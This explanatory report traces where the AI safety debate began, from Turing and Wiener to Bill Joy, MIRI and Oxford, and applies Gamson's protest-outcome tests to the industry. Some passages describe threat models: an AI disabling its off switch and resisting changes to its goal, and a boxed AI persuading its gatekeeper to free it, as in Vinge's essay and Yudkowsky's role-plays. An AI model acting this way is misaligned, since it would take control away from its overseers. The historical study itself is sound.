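# Did the AI safety debate begin in Silicon Valley, and how has that shaped the industry's response?

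## What "began in Silicon Valley" could mean, and how to judge an industry's response

The AI safety debate is about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control, and what to do about it. In 2026 the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology, which is unusual for an industry accused of causing danger. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that in September a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. It also reports that several heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown.

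Much of the debate concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), summarises the usual argument for it. As AI systems grow more capable, they will carry out longer sequences of actions towards a goal without human supervision. Their developers may have specified the goal badly, or training may have produced a different goal from the one intended. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, a system with the wrong goal would tend to gather resources, which would bring it into conflict with people. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The systems that cause most concern come from frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable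 models.

Two communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, took up the worry early. The rationalists are an online community around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with money and careers. It started with global poverty and later turned much of its attention to existential risk, and its donors now fund much AI safety work. The two communities overlap so heavily that Texas Public Radio lists Yudkowsky among the effective altruists. A third group, AI ethics, studies and campaigns against present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. Some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms.

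Researchers disagree about whether AI ethics is part of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, but they find that many researchers in practice reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. They think the boundary matters because it affects which researchers count as experts and get a place in political discussions. It also affects where the debate can be said to have begun. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, which counts as an AI safety dispute inside a Silicon Valley company under the broad definition but as part of a neighbouring debate under the narrow one. People who say that the AI safety debate began in Silicon Valley generally have the narrow definition in mind,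 so the rest of this report uses it and treats the ethics critics as a comparison.

### Three beginnings and three Silicon Valleys

"Began" can refer to the first statement of the idea, the first organised movement or the first public dispute. An idea may be in print for decades before anyone founds an organisation around it, and the organisation may then work for years before anyone with power disputes its claims.

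"Silicon Valley" is just as loose a term. It can mean the strip of California south of San Francisco, or the computing industry, wherever its offices are. It can also mean the industry's investors, founders and donors, their money, and the people they marry, hire and argue with. This third sense is the vaguest. Holden Karnofsky, for example, founded Coefficient Giving, an organisation that funds effective altruist causes including AI safety. He also works at Anthropic, and Texas Public Radio notes that he is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with her brother Dario. A grant from Coefficient Giving to a university in England arguably comes from Silicon Valley in the third sense, but not in the first.

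The answer can therefore depend on which meaning of "began" is paired with which meaning of "Silicon Valley". In 1951, in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that thinking machines might one day take control. If "began" means the first statement of the idea, an early warning like Turing's is evidence against an origin in the Valley as a place or as a source of money. It is only weak evidence against an origin in the computer industry, because Turing worked on one of the first computers, when that industry barely existed. If "began" means the first organised movement, an institute that opened in another American state with donations from software entrepreneurs would have begun outside the Valley as a place but inside it as a circle of donors. Public disputes are even harder to locate, because the argument may take place in newspapers and parliaments around the world while the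 main participants work a few miles apart.

The social circle matters most to the question of how the industry has responded, because it separates critics who have access to the companies from those who do not. An insider here means a critic who works for, founded, funds or belongs to the social circle of the companies criticised. Outside opposition comes from people with no such tie, who act through courts, contracts, elections or protest. Insiders include both founders, who can stop a product launch, and junior researchers, who cannot, so it is necessary to state the tie in each case.

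### Gamson's two tests

Judging whether critics "succeeded" requires a consistent measure. The sociologist William Gamson provided one in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson was testing the then common view that American politics was open to newcomers who organised. He assessed each group by two criteria. The first was acceptance, or whether its opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second was new advantages, or whether the people it spoke for gained anything during the challenge or its aftermath.

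Two yes-or-no tests give four outcomes. Suppose that residents near a factory form a committee and ask the managers to halve its emissions.

| | The factory halves its emissions | Emissions stay as they were |
|---|---|---|
| The managers negotiate with the committee | Full response | Co-optation |
| The managers refuse to deal with it | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Co-optation is the outcome easiest to mistake for success. The residents have a seat on an advisory panel and their chairwoman appears in the company's annual report, but the air is as dirty as before. Pre-emption can look like defeat to the people who campaigned, because nobody answered their letters, even though the air is now cleaner.

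The example also raises two difficulties. The factory might have fitted new filters because they saved fuel, in which case the table is wrong to list the committee as the cause. Or the managers might cut emissions by a tenth and announce that they have listened. Someone then has to decide how much of a demand counts as its substance, preferably by checking what the critics originally asked for.

Gamson drew his 53 groups at random from hundreds, and Fuller reports that 49 percent of them, about 26, won most or all of the new advantages they sought. According to Giugni, groups did better if they had a single issue rather than several, gave their members some private benefit for taking part, or had a centralised, bureaucratic organisation that avoided internal splits.

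The best-known finding is that groups that used violence succeeded more often, while groups that only suffered it did badly. Gamson disliked how other scholars interpreted this. In Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, he pointed out that fewer than 30 percent of his groups had any violent encounters, and that he had expressly declined in his book to conclude that violence works. He took violence as a sign of impatience in groups that were already gaining confidence.

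Gamson published his full dataset, and other researchers reanalysed it with better statistics. Steedly and Foley in 1979 and Frey and colleagues in 1992 found that groups did better when they avoided factional splits and did not try to remove or replace their opponents. Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis, which Giugni regards as the strongest threat to Gamson's results, found instead that organisation and tactics had no effect and that success came with broad national crises. If the first two studies are right, AI critics who ask for safety tests before a model's release should do better than those who want the companies shut down. But if Goldstone is right, both may have to wait for a crisis, and how well they organise in the meantime matters little.

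Another criticism, from the sociologist Morris Zelditch, is that Gamson did not distinguish challengers from people who were already members of the political system. A chief executive who warns about his own product is already accepted, so he passes the first test almost automatically and only the second is informative. For a neighbourhood group fighting a data centre, a meeting with the company may be a real gain.

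Gamson's four outcomes are better treated as a way of sorting cases than as a theory with evidence behind it. Giugni observes that Gamson himself made little use of them in his statistics, which mostly keep the two tests apart. Gamson also studied challenges that had ended, whereas the dispute over AI continues, so a case that looks like co-optation in 2026 could look different in a few years.

### What insiders might achieve

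There are three rival predictions about what happens when an industry's critics come from within it.

The hopeful possibility is absorption, in which engineers and executives can follow the technical argument, trust the colleague who makes it, and act on it. If this is right, insiders should get a full response fairly often, including when the concession costs the company money or slows its work.

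Under shaping, or co-optation in Gamson's terms, the industry keeps the critics' language but trims their demands to fit what it already planned to do. A company might publish a safety framework, its own rules for what it will test and which safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable, and then loosen those rules when they begin to delay a release. The critics would have jobs and budgets, and everyone at the company would use their vocabulary.

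The prediction of division concerns the industry's unity more than its sincerity. Insiders would persuade some companies, or some people within a company, and provoke others into open resistance, so the industry would have no common response. There are signs of this in 2026. Amodei and others called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against one. A split could help the critics, since a legislator who wants a safety law can then find companies to support it, but it could equally produce a stalemate. Either way, the two tests have to be applied company by company.

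When concessions require little sacrifice, it is hard to tell whether a firm is absorbing the safety argument or shaping it. A firm that agrees to tests it was already running has conceded nothing, whatever its motives. Its response is more useful as evidence when a safety demand conflicts with a launch date, a large contract or a competitor's lead. Both predictions may also hold at different times, because a small company may absorb the argument and then shape it once investors expect returns.

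### Why a company might want rules, and why its critics might leave

Even a full response can have a second explanation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of the main benefits is protection from new rivals. The American board that licensed airlines, he noted, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The usual name for this is regulatory capture: rules made or bent to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. (Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

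Stigler overstated his claim, which an essay in ProMarket lists as the first of his article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule may improve health or safety and still hurt competition, because large firms can bear its costs more easily. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which is harder for a small innovator to afford, and many smaller American banks closed or were sold after the financial reforms of 2010. This version fits AI better, since mandatory testing could make models safer and also keep start-ups out. But the biggest firms don't always win. Stigler's own figures on oil import quotas show that the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in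 politics than in the market.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how such rules find support. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. People often use his theory as an accusation, but the bootlegger's profits don't affect whether the Baptist is right about drink. In AI, the same person can be both. A founder may sincerely fear the technology and also stand to gain from a licence that competitors cannot afford.

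Insiders without a founder's power face a choice closer to the one that the economist Hirschman (1970) described in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. Members who think their organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). In a later article, he explained that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty holds people back, while voice took time and effort. That view of exit does not quite fit a frontier lab, where an employee who leaves may give up a high salary and the chance to influence what the company does next.

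Exit and voice also differ in how much management learns from them. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's ideas, says that exit can be ambiguous because the firm may not learn what the trouble was, whereas voice conveys a lot of information. A researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons combines the two and removes the ambiguity. But exit also rids an organisation of its most demanding members, and a lab whose worried staff keep leaving will have fewer people to object to the next release.

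## The first warnings about intelligent machines, 1950 to 2000

The fear that machines might replace people is older than the computer. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates it to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in *Darwin among the Machines* that intelligent machines would eventually supplant humans as the dominant form of life. Butler knew only the machines of the steam age, but the scientists who returned to his idea after 1950 had computers, one of which was already learning to play a game better than its programmer.

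### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing presented the idea to radio listeners in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He disputed the common view that nobody can make a machine think for them, and argued that a machine that kept a record of its experiences could learn from a teacher much as a child does. He thought such machines would soon overtake people, since they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave this conclusion only a few sentences and proposed no remedy. He knew the new computer industry well but was not employed by it. He worked for the University of Manchester, whose computer the engineering firm Ferranti had just begun to sell.

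Norbert Wiener gave a fuller argument. He was a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After the Second World War he decided to move from "the greatest secrecy" about his work to "the greatest publicity". IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes this passage of his autobiography as evidence that he thought scientists had a duty to warn the public. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Those who held this belief inferred that a machine's owner can always step in and change its course.

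Wiener's evidence came from the computer industry. An IBM checkers (draughts) program compared the games it had won with those it had lost and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines lose fully effective control of them and can no longer foresee what the machines will do.

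Wiener then added that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is useless. Being able to switch the machine off does not solve this, because the owner also needs to know when to do so. He compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position.

The most influential part of the paper is about the goals people give machines. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. He also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener warned that a machine trained on war games might likewise win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about,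 including national survival. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This is very nearly the alignment problem as researchers describe it now. In a 2013 LessWrong post about Wiener's paper, Jonah Sinick was struck by how much of it overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked, not by rebelling. Other readers make Wiener sound more like science fiction than he was. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes him to suggest that capable machines may question human control, seek to reverse it and then dominate people. Wiener did say that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and he compared the machine to a clever Greek slave who ends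 up directing his Roman master.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an argument for why people might quickly lose control of intelligent machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

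The proviso leaves people relying on the machine for instructions on how to restrain it. Good did not pursue this problem. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. Even so, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He was wrong to think it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century, but he made a good guess about the design, which he thought would probably be a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement.

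Good gave his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire, a publicly funded computing centre. He had written a research report for IBM in 1958 and had first presented the paper's ideas at a conference in Los Angeles in 1962. Of the three men, he had the closest connection with the industry and was the keenest to see the machine built.

### IBM's man replies

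In September 1960 *Science*, which had published Wiener's paper in May, printed a rebuttal by Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer set. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, only what has been put in comes out. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

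Even if Samuel is right that the bottle factory has no will, its owner still goes bankrupt. He wanted to make money but instructed the machine to make bottles, and it followed the instruction. The trouble starts with Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because a machine can derive a harmful step from a harmless-looking order without wanting anything. Samuel's premise is therefore compatible with Wiener's main conclusion.

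Samuel's own program also casts doubt on the slogan about putting in and taking out. In his paper on the experiments, he reported that he gave the machine the rules of checkers, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, without knowing how much weight each deserved. The program found the weights using a method he had supplied, and in 8 or 10 hours of play it learned to beat him. The slogan holds only if "putting in" is taken to include results the programmer could not have predicted, and Wiener was worried about such results.

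Samuel's reply is stronger against the comparison with slavery. A machine without a will has no reason to resent its master, and Wiener never explained how it would acquire one. He had earlier thought a machine could be dangerous without such a reason. In a 1952 paper, which Samuel (1981) quotes in comments drafted for a mathematician at Pittsburgh, Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The two men agreed on that point, but differed over whether human stupidity, embodied in something fast and hard to interrupt, was a danger peculiar to the technology or just an old human failing.

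Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told *Fortune* magazine that machines would one day program and even design other machines, but only after people had shown them how, so people would necessarily remain on top. In the article, Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, he conceded that someone might build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. By 1981 Samuel was at Stanford University and described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" that events had shown to be largely unjustified.

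Burck also reassured businesspeople that the market would punish anyone who trusted machines too far, because a company that handed its judgement over to a computer would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. This assumes that human judgement stays better than the machine's. If the machine's judgement becomes better, the same competition pushes companies to hand over more.

Samuel's response, an early one from industry, was public, serious and wholly negative. It came from one researcher. IBM as a company had little to concede, because Wiener had asked scientists to imagine where new techniques might lead and had not asked any company to stop or change anything.

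### Organised critics in Palo Alto

Silicon Valley's first organised critics of computing worried about a more immediate danger, that computer errors could start a nuclear war. Researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a corporate laboratory that had done much to invent the personal computer, began discussing the risk in 1981. American warning systems had recently produced several false alarms. The discussion grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), incorporated in 1983. Its founders included Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould of PARC, and Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had made his name in AI.

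CPSR campaigned against the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to develop AI for the battlefield, and against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its members argued that nobody could trust software of that size to work the first time, because the only complete test would be a real attack. Wiener had similarly warned in 1960 that gathering enough experience of nuclear war to program a machine properly would probably wipe out humanity. CPSR named its annual award after him.

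These critics worked in the field, several of them for a large technology company, but they aimed their demands at the government. Unlike Good's readers, who feared machines that were too capable, they feared machines that were too unreliable for the power people gave them. Fear of unreliable machines leads more naturally to questions about who deploys a system and whom it hurts. Lucy Suchman, a PARC anthropologist and founding member of CPSR, later became a prominent critic of AI who raised such questions, and Wang cites her in criticising the habit of speaking about risks to "humanity" without asking which people bear them. So the Valley had an organised movement of worried computer scientists by the early 1980s, but it was closer to what is now called AI ethics than to the debate over machines escaping control.

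Meanwhile, the argument about escape was developing elsewhere. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first put it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list of nonfiction. He set it out at length ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA and an aerospace institute in Ohio. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The "singularity" was his name for the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future would fail.

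Vinge thought Good had seen the runaway process but avoided its worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of controlling it and rejected both. The first was to lock it up and examine its answers before using them. He asked readers to imagine a person confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, which competition would favour.

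Vinge also argued that competition would defeat a ban, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This is the weakest step in the paper, since governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that gave them an advantage, and he did not discuss those cases. He accepted that people could influence the starting conditions, and he recommended more work on tools that extend human intelligence. In 1998 he debated the singularity on an email list with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and a selection of the posts survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

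### Bill Joy asks for research to stop

The first famous warning from inside Silicon Valley came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998 he got talking in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and welcomed it. Joy had always regarded such machines as science fiction. Hearing the case from someone he respected alarmed him, and he gave a short talk on the subject to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. According to the editor's note to Joy's talk in *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, the Academy could not print it at the time because Joy had an agreement with *Wired* magazine, which ran a much longer version in April 2000.

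In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He argued that all three had the power to self-replicate, so that a robot or an engineered microbe, unlike a bomb, could make copies of itself. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, which he thought would make possible an intelligent robot and, soon afterwards, a robot species that could replace humans.

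Unlike Turing or Wiener, Joy saw commerce as central to the problem. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". Joy had designed microprocessors and software for 25 years, and he now thought he might himself be making the tools that others would use to build humanity's replacement. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research, with international checks to ensure compliance.

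The best-known reply came within weeks from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and director of PARC, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher who consulted for PARC. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision. They wrote that futurists in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither came about, they argued, because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours drastically slowed the technology, and consumer boycotts were now doing the same to genetically modified food. They said Joy had left society out of his forecast and had treated enormous steps, such as the one from self-copying molecules to a robot species, as if they were small.

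They also thought his worries about robots were premature, arguing that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old child. That part of the reply now looks wrong. Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat him four decades earlier, and computers have since learned to do far more.

The argument about society is better, but it supports Joy's case more than his critics seem to have intended. Nuclear power slowed down because people organised against it and because reactors failed at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Someone had to warn the public, and waiting for an accident is a poor plan if the accident might be irreversible. Brown and Duguid partly conceded this. They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, whose warning of famine, they said, had helped to prevent it, and they ended by thanking Joy for saying that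 there could be trouble ahead.

Others opposed Joy's proposal of relinquishment but disagreed about the danger. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and called the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos short-sighted for dismissing it, though he and Dertouzos both opposed relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay on the technology-enthusiast site Extropy.org, called the proposal unrealistic and criticized Joy for ignoring people who had studied these questions for years.

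Joy did well on Gamson's first test, acceptance. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, noted that the article was "getting a lot of buzz", that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and at several forums of the Aspen Institute, and that he had co-chaired the President's advisory committee on information technology. Few protest groups get such a hearing. But Joy had most of that standing before he wrote any criticism, and Zelditch objects to counting the acceptance of people who already belong. Joy's peers debated with him as a distinguished colleague, but they had no need to negotiate with him because he represented no members and could not call a strike or a boycott.

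Joy failed the second test outright. Neither the computer industry nor the US government gave up research into intelligent machines, and he stayed at Sun until 2003 and later joined Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm. By the definitions used here the result is co-optation, although nobody offered him the bargain that word suggests. He had asked for a worldwide halt in three fields at once, and any company that complied alone would have left the work to its competitors. An organisation might have broken the demand into smaller ones and kept pressing them after the magazine issue went off sale.

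## The Singularity Institute, Oxford and their technology donors, 2000 to 2014

The people who turned worry about intelligent machines into a movement met on email lists in the late 1990s, and one of the most active among them wanted a superintelligent machine built as soon as possible.

One of these lists belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group that had started in Los Angeles. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind, for example to live much longer. In December 1998 two members disagreed about whether a superintelligent machine would be morally good. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then studying in London, pointed out that very intelligent people can be wicked, and a mind may recognise what is right without being moved to do it. He wanted the builders to give the machine strong moral drives and take as many precautions as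 they had time for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, thought this "exactly the wrong answer". He expected people to make mistakes when they wrote values into a machine, and feared that the mistakes would grow as the machine improved itself (Yudkowsky, 1998). A rule to preserve human life, combined with a rigid definition of "human", might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He preferred to program the machine to look for correct answers and to leave morality to it. Wiener had used *The Monkey's Paw* to express the same worry, but he saw it as a reason for caution, while Yudkowsky saw it as a reason not to interfere.

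### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for it. According to the institute's own history, the founders' goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

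Yudkowsky had argued for this goal in 1997, with reasoning he later criticized in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that people should build a superintelligence whether or not life has meaning. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so building one cannot be a mistake. If life does have a meaning, people have so far failed to agree on what it is and need a greater intelligence to find it.

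The argument assumes that a machine that discovers what is right will do it. Yudkowsky came to think that he had confused what people mean by "right" with a line of reasoning that would compel some possible mind to act. Bostrom had made nearly the same objection in 1998.

Yudkowsky gave up the argument slowly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described the design features that would make a machine benevolent, but he still regarded them as a contingency plan and meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. The institute began developing a programming language, Flare, but cancelled it in 2003.

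Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking changed decisively in late 2002, when he went back to his 1997 designs and asked what they would have done. As he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he saw that very few of the possible designs would have good results, and that good intentions would not make up for choosing a wrong one. He had previously defended speed on the grounds that less careful people might build AI first, but being ahead is no help if even the most careful project will fail. He compared the situation to a minefield, where the only sound rule is not to step on ground until you know it is safe.

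These are recollections, and they make a neat conversion story, but the 1998 email confirms that he once held the view he says he abandoned. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to the new rule in a comment under the post, calling the strategy risky. He thought anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things and take so long that somebody else would build the first powerful system. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that the outcome will be good. The dispute has lasted because both are right about different questions, how a race works and what winning it would be worth.

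The institute was less consistent than its founder. In 2007 it appointed Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, as director of research. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute helped start his OpenCog project in 2008, and Google paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer.

Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's thought experiment about the imprisoned machine. In three role-plays between 2002 and 2005, he played an AI confined to a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. All three gatekeepers let him out. Three role-plays are weak evidence about real machines, but they suggest that nobody should rely on a gatekeeper's willpower.

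### From Atlanta to Stanford

The institute spent its first years in the Atlanta area and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, matched others' donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisors. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. Later summits alternated between the Bay Area and New York and covered brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI. Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who feared it, both spoke at the 2012 summit. To concentrate on research, the institute sold the event to Singularity University at the end of that year.

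All this was very small in scale. In 2009 a former contractor stole $118,803 from the institute, more than Thiel had offered in matching funds. The researcher Katja Grace remembers about twenty people in the South Bay who were worried about AI that year. Many new supporters came through Yudkowsky's writing. He founded the forum LessWrong in February 2009, and a year later began to publish a Harry Potter story about rational thinking. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first came across it through that story.

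Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, was the other important early donor. He and Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010 to 2011. Tallinn made his money in Europe, though eBay, of San Jose, bought Skype in 2005. The donors gave as private individuals, and no company had taken up the cause. But Thiel and Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, so they were soon funding both the warnings about AI and its development.

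### Oxford, Cambridge and Boston

Bostrom meanwhile went to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Its money came from James Martin, a British computer consultant and author who had worked for IBM and had endowed a school at the university for research on the problems of the 21st century.

Oxford and California were linked from the start. Bostrom's institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote many of the posts that led to LessWrong, according to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The economist Robin Hanson, who had started the blog, was a research associate at Oxford. A British university therefore helped to build the forum that people now associate with Berkeley. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later co-wrote a chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, about how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and when an AI might deserve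 moral concern.

In 2012 Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In 2014 Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, brought the movement's argument to a wide public and to prominent technologists.

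### The core argument

That argument starts from the claim that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goal is. In this debate, intelligence means skill at finding actions that lead to a goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could be brilliant at physics, engineering and persuasion and use all three to make more paperclips.

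The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added the other half of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). According to Timelines Wiki's summary, he argued that drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition will emerge in any sufficiently advanced AI. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make a million more clips if it keeps running, but there is a one in ten chance that its owners will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would then gain it 100,000 clips on average. If the work of disabling it would reduce output by less than that, a machine that always takes the action with the highest expected number of clips will do it, even with no fear of death or dislike of people. For similar reasons, the machine would have reason to get more steel, money and computers. It would also have reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a machine that no longer cared about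 paperclips would make fewer of them.

Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. These goals would make the systems dangerous to people, who can switch them off and who use the same resources.

Two further premises support the conclusion that the result would be a catastrophe rather than a nuisance. The first is that the machine will be too powerful for people to stop, perhaps after an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. The second is that its goal will probably be bad unless the designers take great care, because the things people value are a tiny fraction of what a machine could pursue.

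Hanson disputed the premise about power in a long exchange of posts with Yudkowsky in 2008, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He expected improvements to come from many places and spread through the economy, so no single machine would suddenly outgrow all the others. If he is right, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes, though they could still lose control gradually.

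In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that an advanced AI would pursue goals at all. He compared it to Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He called this kind of software a tool, as distinct from an agent, which carries out the action it calculates to be best. Since nearly all software worked as a tool, he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he thought a sufficiently capable tool could help solve the safety problem. He answered the objection that people would build agents anyway to beat their rivals by saying that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory.

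The word "reckless" was the weak point. Customers will pay for a system that does the whole job, so an ordinary company can want an agent for that reason alone, and AI companies now sell agents because of that demand.

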